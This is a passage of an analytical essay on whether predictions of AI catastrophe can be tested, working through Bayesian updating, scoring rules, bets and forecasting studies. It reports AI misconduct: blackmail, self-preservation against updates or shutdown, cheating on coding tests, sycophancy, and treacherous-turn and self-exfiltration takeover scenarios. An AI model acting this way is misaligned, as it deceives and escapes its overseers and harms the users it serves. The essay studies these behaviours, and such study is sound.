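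The first premise is too strong, because the book's online supplement goes some way towards making a prediction that can be tested on existing systems. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, the supplement says that an AI trained to be friendly will unsurprisingly act friendly in conditions like those of its training. Elsewhere it says that the evidence to look at is behaviour in strange and high-pressure situations, where it predicts that AIs will depart from what their makers intended. If models kept behaving as intended under all kinds of unusual pressure, the theory would look less plausible.

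But the prediction is loose, because the authors don't say how often or how badly models should misbehave. They also warn that lessons from today's models may not apply to a superintelligence, which might rewrite itself or run on new algorithms. That caution is sensible, but if it holds, bad behaviour in today's models reveals as little about a superintelligence as good behaviour does.

Some undated accounts make clearer predictions. *Appendices*, by Ajeya Cotra, supplements a report on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Cotra expects a takeover eventually if companies keep training more powerful systems on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for unintended behaviour and train it away. She doesn't consider a takeover inevitable, but thinks that if humanity avoids one, it will be because people became worried enough to switch to another strategy.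 She names the method she thinks will fail and includes a section on what would change her mind. Her prediction would still be hard to test if companies changed their methods and no takeover followed, because she would expect that too.

### Evidence that fits more than one theory

The dispute over the second premise is mainly about a list. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give six examples of what they call alien drives:

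- An early version of Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems, for example by returning the answers that the tests expected instead of solving the problem.
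- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

The authors say these cases are just what their theory predicts and conflict with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is "distinctly human, not alien", since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They conclude that the list favours a "human drives" theory.

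The two sides are comparing the alien theory with different rivals, so both could be right. Suppose the six cases had an 80% chance of occurring if AIs have alien drives, 80% if they have human ones, and 20% if AI is easy to make nice. The six cases would then favour the alien theory over the theory that AI is easy to make nice by 4 to 1, but they would not help decide between alien and human drives.

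Other evidence better distinguishes the last two. The pseudonymous writer S.K., who reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with a reply to each passage, mentions a ChatGPT model that took on a persona obsessed with spirals, and the "spiritual bliss" that Claude models drift into when they talk to each other. Few people behave like this. S.K. also notes that the instructions thought to have set off Grok's outburst only told it not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect. Hardly anyone given that instruction would pretend to be Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling players of the video game Minecraft into a small box to protect them.

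Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the premise that AIs are alien. Developers begin by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it must learn early what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness". This plausibly gives it many human-like ways of representing the world. An AI could also have a mix of human and alien drives, which would explain both the blackmail and the spirals.

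People might not be safe even if an AI's drives are human. One commenter on the forum copy said that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably because of selfish preferences, and S.K. doubts that controlling AIs with human drives would be any easier than preventing the rise of Nazism. Another commenter rightly pointed out that this is a different argument from the one in the book. A defender who switches to it should acknowledge that they have given up the claim that the AI's preferences would be alien.

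Neither side has much of a record of predicting these behaviours. The same commenter traced the cheating to work by other researchers. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he only realised in 2001 that aligning an AI with human interests might be a problem. Anyone who knew the bicycle result could have predicted that coding models would exploit their tests, without any theory of alien minds. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that researchers would set up opportunities for AI treachery and get confusing results, but he didn't say that the treachery would look alien. Barnett and his co-authors offered their "human drives" reading in November 2025, after all six cases, and cite no earlier forecast of their own.

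The critics have a stronger case when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. S.K. replies that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the pair's earlier expectations were wrong.

The complaint is weaker where it concerns the absence of plots. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If so, the theory was testable and failed, and it can be called unfalsifiable only if its defenders then dropped the prediction. But Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* in 2014, long before chatbots could hold a useful conversation, so he didn't invent the idea to explain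 away friendly chatbots. He wrote that an AI with bad goals might cooperate while it was weak and attack once it was strong enough to win. S.K. makes a similar point about current models, which couldn't yet take over or survive without people and so would gain nothing by trying. Bostrom's idea does make the theory harder to test, because a harmless AI and a patient, dangerous one would both behave well at first. As models become more capable of causing a disaster, the absence of any attempt should count more heavily against the theory.

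Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, which discusses a finding that seems to favour the optimists. They answer that the important thing is the whole machinery that determines which "mask" an AI wears, not any one mask. This reply is consistent with their theory, but it shifts from behaviour researchers have observed to causes nobody can yet observe.

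Bayes' rule limits how often anyone can reason this way. If seeing an AI misbehave would raise someone's confidence in a theory, then not seeing it must lower that confidence. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in the alien theory, and thinks misbehaviour in a new test is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Misbehaviour should raise the reader's confidence to 60%, and good behaviour should lower it to 20%. A reader whose confidence would stay at 50% after good behaviour can't also count misbehaviour as support.

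### Untested and false

The third premise is the most likely to mislead readers, because calling a theory "unfalsifiable" sounds like calling it wrong, although an untestable claim can still be true. Barnett and his co-authors partly recognise this. They say their biggest objection is that the book's methods are closer to theology, not that the book is mistaken, since scientists are often mistaken. They mean that it builds long chains of reasoning about ideal beings that don't exist, and explains its concepts through allegories whose meaning is unclear.

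A lack of tests makes high confidence harder to justify. If every observation so far was equally likely under both views, none of it should have changed anyone's confidence. Someone who began at 50% and is now at 95% has moved from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1. Without evidence to explain it, that shift must have come from arguments. A more accurate premise would be that a theory with no distinctive tests deserves no more credence than its arguments support.

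A commenter on the forum copy argues that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence for them. He is right that arguments can change what it is reasonable to believe, as mathematical proofs do. But a valid argument is only as reliable as its premises, and some of these are claims about how neural networks learn. The book compares training with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use birth control. The Mechanize essay objects that evolution could only adjust a small genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. Another commenter replies that developers have much less control than this suggests, because they adjust all those connections with a fairly simple rule. Researchers could settle at least some of this dispute by experiment.

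Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, called its central thesis unproven. He thought it depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These questions are a reason to doubt the authors' near-certainty, but anyone nearly certain that the authors are wrong would also need confident answers to them.

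The cookie example used by Barnett and colleagues has a similar weakness. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, it could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. That is correct because people have long experience of coworkers, who almost never poison anyone. There is no such record for superintelligence, so optimists need some other reason to start from a low probability. A chatbot's friendly tone is weak evidence for either side, because developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, and a chatbot would probably sound that way whatever its preferences were.

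### Is the charge symmetric?

Defenders of the pessimistic view have replied in online debates that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If one group expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, another expects it to be harmless, and both expect the same events until someone builds one, then neither theory can be tested against the other before then. On this view, it is unfair to call only the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable.

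Critics answer with Popper's standard definition, under which "this will never happen" is falsifiable and "this will happen one day" is not.

Critics and defenders of undated accounts mean different things by "testable". Critics ask whether the logical form of a single claim allows it to be refuted, while defenders ask whether evidence can change the odds between two claims. The defenders' meaning is more useful to someone deciding how worried to be today. If optimists and pessimists gave this year's events the same probability, those events can't favour either side, and optimists gain nothing from the fact that a future catastrophe would refute them.

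The symmetry holds only if the predictions are the same. Pessimists can fairly claim credit against people who thought machines would never write good code or solve hard mathematical problems, but not against the founders of Mechanize, who expect AI to become capable enough to do all valuable work.

Both sides also compare AI with an asteroid. Critics say an astronomer who foresaw an impact could tell others where to look for the asteroid beforehand, so someone who predicts an AI catastrophe should also be able to predict something that can be checked beforehand. Defenders can reply that an astronomer who expects a hit and one who expects a near miss would expect to see the asteroid in the same places in the sky until shortly before it arrived.

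The case of the asteroid 2024 YR4 supports the critics. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1%, then fell almost to zero within a week because new observations had narrowed down its orbit. A hit and a miss looked nearly identical from the ground, but astronomers could tell them apart almost eight years in advance from small differences in position, because they agree on the laws of motion. AI researchers have no agreed law that connects the behaviour of today's models with that of a superintelligence, so they disagree even about which observations are relevant. This makes confident optimism about AI hard to test as well.

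### Whether optimists take more risk

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also make claims of their own, so readers can ask how much those claims expose them to being wrong.

| Their claim | What would count against it | What Yudkowsky and Soares expect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can make AI safer by releasing versions, finding problems and fixing them | The same problems return, or get worse, as models become more capable | The fixes will work on weak systems but fail on a superintelligence |
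| AI will pass through a long stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not take over | A rapid jump from easily controlled systems to unstoppable ones | Even slow progress would not save us |
| The most plausible future risks already have direct precedents, such as sycophancy and cheating | A disaster of a kind that no earlier system had shown on a smaller scale | The decisive failure could appear only once an AI is strong enough |

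On the whole, later events could more easily count against the optimists' claims. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems, and their view would have looked much worse if the patches had failed. But S.K. points out that a pessimist can also expect patches to work for a while. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company improves several generations of its AI before it discovers that the latest one is working against it, partly because researchers can't read the model's reasoning. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it does show that progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is less decisive than the essay implies.

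Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that each new generation of AI will be easier to control than the last, and a pessimist gives 70%. Each success favours the optimist by only 1.29 to 1. After five successes in a row, the optimist would be ahead by 3.5 to 1 if the results were independent. A single failure would favour the pessimist by 3 to 1, cutting the optimist's lead to about 1.2 to 1.

Those percentages are invented, because the essay gives none. It doesn't say how much bad behaviour would be too much, or how many failed patches would change its authors' minds. "Rarely, if ever" has no threshold, so they could keep using the phrase as incidents became more common. They have written down few clear predictions of their own, though they ask the pessimists to make theirs in advance.

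The dispute over speed has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with dragons that people are trying to enslave, which will roast their masters once mature, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They prefer to compare AI with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Microsoft is real, but it consists of people who would also die in a catastrophe, so its behavior is little evidence of how an equally powerful AI with other interests would behave.

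### When nobody is left to keep score

Nobody could confirm that a forecast of human extinction had come true, however well it was worded, because no one would be left to do so.

This destroys the incentive to be honest that scoring rules are supposed to create. Let q be the probability that a forecaster really gives to extinction by some date, and p the probability they report. If someone could score both outcomes, the expected Brier score would be:

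q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

It is lowest when p equals q, so honesty pays. But only survivors keep records, so the part of the penalty that anyone will ever see is:

(1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p is 0, whatever q is. A forecaster who believes the risk is 40% but cares only about their reputation should therefore say there is none. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. If people survive to compare forecasts, whoever gave the lowest number gets the best score, even if the true risk was high and humanity was lucky.

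Bets run into a similar difficulty, since a pessimist who wins can't collect. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. One commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues suggested taking $1,000 in 2026 and returning $2,000 plus interest in 2035 if the world was still normal enough for money to matter. The optimist calculated that he would need 2.56 times his stake. He expected his investments to grow by 7.5% a year, which multiplies them by 1.92 over nine years, and he divided that by 0.75 because he guessed there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons.

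Such a bet is some evidence of what people believe. Someone who borrows on terms that require twice the market return should expect to gain only if they think there is more than a 50% chance that they will never have to repay, or that the money will be worthless by then. But the pessimist said that money would lose its value if everyone was dead or if there was "infinite abundance", so he might accept the bet because he expected AI to make everyone rich. The optimist's terms are also a poor guide to his view of extinction, because he thought he was far more likely to lose his money to an unreliable borrower than to extinction.

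The problem of having nobody left to check a prediction affects sudden, total catastrophes most. If an AI tried to take over and failed, or killed a million people and was then stopped, many survivors could compare the event with what each side had said. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an attempt by a true superintelligence would succeed, so on their view such a failure could only come from a weaker system. Nobody could ever record that the central claim in their title had come true.

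### Catastrophes without a decisive event

If a catastrophe unfolded gradually, as some accounts predict, people would survive for a long time and could check the prediction, but they might never agree on whether it had come true.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a world in which AI systems get better at pursuing whatever people can measure. They might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, or increase people's wealth on paper while people lose real control over resources. Improvements in many of the usual statistics, such as incomes and crime figures, would therefore fit both his account and the view that AI was making life better. To tell the two apart, someone would need an independent way to find out whether people were really safer or in control. That could be difficult, because Christiano also expected AI to become better at making people feel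 certain without helping them know more.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, has no decisive event either. If AI slowly replaces workers, soldiers, artists and officials, governments and companies have less reason to care what ordinary people want. Elections might continue throughout. One observer could say that people lost control when they stopped earning most of the income, and another that they lost it when officials could no longer understand the AI's advice. A third could say that people still had control because they could vote.

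The fall of the Roman Republic is a useful comparison. A Roman who warned in 60 BC that the Republic would lose its power to one man would have been right. But historians have dated its end to 49 BC, when Julius Caesar marched on Italy, to 31 BC, when Octavian defeated his last rival, and to 27 BC, when the Senate gave Octavian the name Augustus. Augustus claimed to have handed the state back to the Senate and people, and Romans kept electing consuls every year. Two people betting on the warning would have had to agree first on what counted as losing power. It was still a good warning, and a Roman who waited for an undeniable event before acting on it would have acted too late.

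Accounts like these are also hard to test because they describe a permanent loss. Observers might agree that people had very little influence in some year, but they couldn't confirm that people would never get it back. An optimist could always say that the loss was temporary, much as the signatories of the letter to Bernanke could say that inflation was still coming.

Gradual accounts are nevertheless easier to test than a sudden takeover in one respect, because they describe damage that builds up over years while people are still around to notice. If AI came to do most of the work in some country and its citizens could still change their government's policies and get a large share of the income, that would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' account. If ordinary people's influence shrank as AI's share of the work rose, that would support the account, even if nobody could say which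 day people lost control.

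## Ways to test an undated account before the catastrophe

People can test an undated account of AI takeover early if it predicts something about the years before the takeover. The test needs an indicator, an observable earlier event that is more probable under the account than under a rival view.

Suppose one account holds that capable AI systems will try to keep themselves running, and its rival holds that they will let people switch them off. Next year a laboratory will check whether its new model sabotages its own shutdown. The chance of sabotage is 60% if the first account is right and 20% if the rival is. A reader who starts out undecided multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

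if the model sabotages its shutdown: 1/1 × 60/20 = 3/1, a probability of 75%

if it does not: 1/1 × 40/80 = 1/2, a probability of 33%

The reader learns something from either result, and the test doesn't require anyone to predict when a takeover would come. Before the test, the reader should think sabotage 40% likely. There is then a 40% chance that their confidence in the account will rise by 25 points and a 60% chance that it will fall by about 17, so the average size of the change is 20 points.

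A more dramatic event can be a much worse indicator. Suppose a reader has 50% confidence in the account, and the chance that an AI kills a thousand people next year is 2% under the account and 0.1% under its rival. Such a disaster would raise the reader's confidence to 95%, but it probably won't happen, and a year without it would lower their confidence only to 49.5%. On average, their confidence would move by about one percentage point. Forecasters call this kind of average the value of information. It depends on how far each outcome would move the reader's confidence and how likely they think each outcome is.

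### Asking experts for indicators

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to collect good indicators of extinction from AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and then named earlier events that would change that probability a lot. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, though sometimes only if another event had happened first. The result is a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

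The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite rules. One is about AI systems shutting people out of public life. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. A question like this would be an early test of Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*. But a "no" would be weak evidence against it, because under the account people could keep voting while their votes matter less and less.

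Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question's value as a percentage of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response from society, scored 6.3%. The one about shutting people out scored 3.6%. Among ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, the best scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. "Human-machine intelligence parity", which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought would mean little for policy, scored 0.14%.

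The panel had only eight people, all fairly sceptical about extinction. The scores also measure what forecasters say would change their minds. Someone who says today that mass deaths would raise their estimate tenfold might find reasons in 2030 to raise it less, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they said they would.

### Sceptics and worried experts together

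*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration that the institute ran between the two sides in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their views. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.1% for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Eleven worried participants, AI safety researchers and other specialists, began at 25%. Under the project's strict definition, humanity had to go extinct, or its population or economy had to stay tiny for a million years.

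Participants met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position before they looked for useful questions. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all with a deadline of 2030.

The final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

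The table gives some of the answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
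| Two superpowers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
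| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first row is the closest to the Sable story, in which an AI steals its own weights, gathers money and runs where nobody is watching it. It was also the best question for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair in detail. A sceptic they call Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a finding, so the gap they should expect is:

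0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly lower figure, 21.5, about 5% less than the original gap. Learning the answer to the best question anyone found would therefore narrow the gap by roughly one point out of 23, mostly because a few uneventful years would reassure Yael, while Blake's view would hardly change either way.

This is partly because someone's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. Likewise, someone 95% sure of catastrophe can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 50%. People who are already nearly certain, whether Yudkowsky or Blake, can't expect any indicator to change their estimates much.

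Worried participants most wanted evidence about progress in alignment. Sceptics wanted evidence about lethal technology and about AI systems found to be seeking power, because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. Neither group thought an ordinary rise in economic growth would matter, although people often discuss it as a sign of danger.

Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable if those people follow the evidence closely, but the alignment researchers and superforecasters will themselves need some other indicator to go by. Christiano, one of the five named researchers, warned in November 2026 of a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months, which gives little reason to think he has halved his estimate.

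Some answers differed between the ten-minute and hour-long versions of the exercise. Participants forecast the effect of "escalating warning shots", in which AIs kill large and growing numbers of people. If those deaths occurred, the worried group's estimate rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but fell to 17% in the hour-long one. Perhaps some of them thought longer about how governments would react, but a reader shouldn't rely much on an indicator when forecasters disagree about whether it should raise or lower their estimate.

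The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The thousand-year question covers milder outcomes than the one for 2100, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly seems to be about timing.

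### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Two people who disagree can also look for a question on which their forecasts differ and record the odds. Christiano and Yudkowsky both consider AI dangerous but disagree about how suddenly it will become powerful. In November 2021 they argued about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms of a bet early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and took Yudkowsky's forecast to be 16%.

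Both thought it unlikely, so the two possible results were worth very different amounts. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. No gold medal would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet with Yudkowsky. A reader who had considered the two men's views equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's a 67% chance. A reader who had given it only a 10% chance should move to 18%, and would need to see Yudkowsky win seven independent bets of this size in total to pass 90%.

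Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, but even that may be too much. A commenter objected that neither of them had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, so it was a poor test of their theories.

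How much credit Yudkowsky deserves also depends on whom he is compared with. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, so the result favours him over them by about 7 to 1.

Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These commitments are useful because he made them before he knew the result. But he also called the bet "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, and the bet had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone.

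Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test, an event Yudkowsky considered so unlikely that its occurrence would clearly show he was wrong, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and would then have almost no time to collect his winnings.

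Even a forecast about a mathematics contest proved ambiguous. Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed both whether an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025 and whether an AI built before that year's contest would win gold. Christiano had to explain that he meant the second version on the Manifold prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The July result satisfied both versions, but a system that first reached gold standard that October would have satisfied only the first, leaving them to argue over the outcome.

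*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a newer bet, with much larger stakes, that five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

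This bet will resolve early enough for the winner to use the money, and it should provide strong evidence about speed. The worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a 43% chance to a year of growth above 15% before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, so such a year would favour the worried group's view of growth by more than 20 to 1. But a year like that would probably make the two groups disagree more about catastrophe, because many sceptics saw little connection between growth and danger. One worried participant said that surviving such a year would be reassuring.

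### Bets on the end of the world

Caplan (2017) published the best-known bet on extinction in which the optimist pays first. Bryan Caplan, an economist, sent Yudkowsky $100, so Yudkowsky can use the money before any extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the surface of the Earth on that date.

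The bet is in effect a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in the comments. Doubling money over 13 years takes a real return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to $129 by 2030. Agreeing to repay $200 would then make sense, on money alone, only if he thought he had less than a 65% chance of being alive to repay it. So the terms seem to imply that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%.

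Yudkowsky ruled out that reading when he wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, and he hoped, partly as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to save the world. As another commenter noted, the stakes were also trivial compared with what either man would earn in 13 years. If people are still alive in 2030, Caplan will win the bet, but his win will show very little about Yudkowsky's undated claim.

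In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. Because less than four years remained, the loan costs Colbourn more than 19% a year. Assuming the 2% return used above, the terms make sense for him only if he thinks the probability of extinction by 2030 is roughly 46% or more. This is a stronger sign of belief than the first bet, though the sum is still small.

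Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Some pessimists may be unable to borrow. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*, about a larger bet with a deadline at the end of 2027, one participant said they could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at an interest rate of about 10% that was not guaranteed to last. Pessimists may also doubt their own dates, or care about what happens to their families if they are wrong. The absence of borrowing is some evidence that few of them are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but it is not evidence about the long run.

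One bet comes closer to the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said they had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that he would owe them $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept those terms if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. The bet has no deadline, and it tests the conditional claim directly. But he keeps the $10 if nobody builds such an AI, so he could profit without any test of his theory.

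### Does accuracy now say anything about risk later?

If people who expect a catastrophe also made better short-term forecasts than people who don't, that would be a reason to take them more seriously. We can check this using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part between June and October. They worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others forecast better.

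By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that these questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and progress in AI, and that one aim was to see whether short-term accuracy was linked to estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The median AI expert had given extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the median superforecaster had, so when whole groups are compared, higher risk estimates were not linked to better or worse accuracy.

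This comparison is rough because the experts included specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate as well as AI, and their scores on carbon capture are weak evidence of how well they judge superintelligence. The experts came closer on the Olympiad. Their median forecast for an AI's first gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but both groups were years too late. In the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also about as accurate as the rest.

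Even a clear link between short-term accuracy and views on extinction would be limited evidence about which views are right. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI but still disagreed about extinction. Much of their disagreement must therefore concern what happens after the short-term questions resolve. Nearly all the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that resolve within two years. In one long-running competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how much of that skill applies to forecasts 75 years ahead.

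In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a partial substitute for checking forecasts against events, called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say about a question that nobody can settle in time. This encourages them to understand views they don't share, and organisers can score the predictions immediately. But if the whole group shares a mistaken assumption, the best scores will go to people who predict the group's mistaken answers.

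### Dates counted from a trigger

Someone has tried to hold Yudkowsky to a deadline that runs from an event instead of a calendar date. In the Manifold market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a 24-month period begins when advanced AI systems receive a larger share of the world's income than human workers do. Traders have put a 46% chance on Yudkowsky publicly admitting that he was wrong if some people are still alive when the period ends.

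The trigger is fairly easy to measure, and the 24-month window makes it hard to argue that the disaster is merely late. But Yudkowsky didn't choose the trigger. His claim is about superintelligence, and he could say that AI short of that might mostly automate an economy. Manifold also cancels the question if everyone dies within the 24 months, so the 46% is a forecast of how he would behave if people survived and doesn't estimate how likely survival is.

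A conditional forecast is void if its trigger never occurs. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also giving a probability for the trigger, which people can score either way.

A forecast's condition can also be too close to the outcome it predicts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used, among other methods, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, a defender could say that the singularity had not started. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to define the singularity's start without reference to superintelligence, for example as a stated rate of improvement lasting three months.

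Choosing a clear starting point for AI is hard. Zvi lists several events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the first AI with a particular ability to the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. He accepts that AI self-improvement has no single starting moment. The point of no return would be a particularly bad starting point, because people might recognise it only long after passing it.

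### Pauses and warnings that work

The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assumed AI development would go "as fast as is technically feasible". In November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

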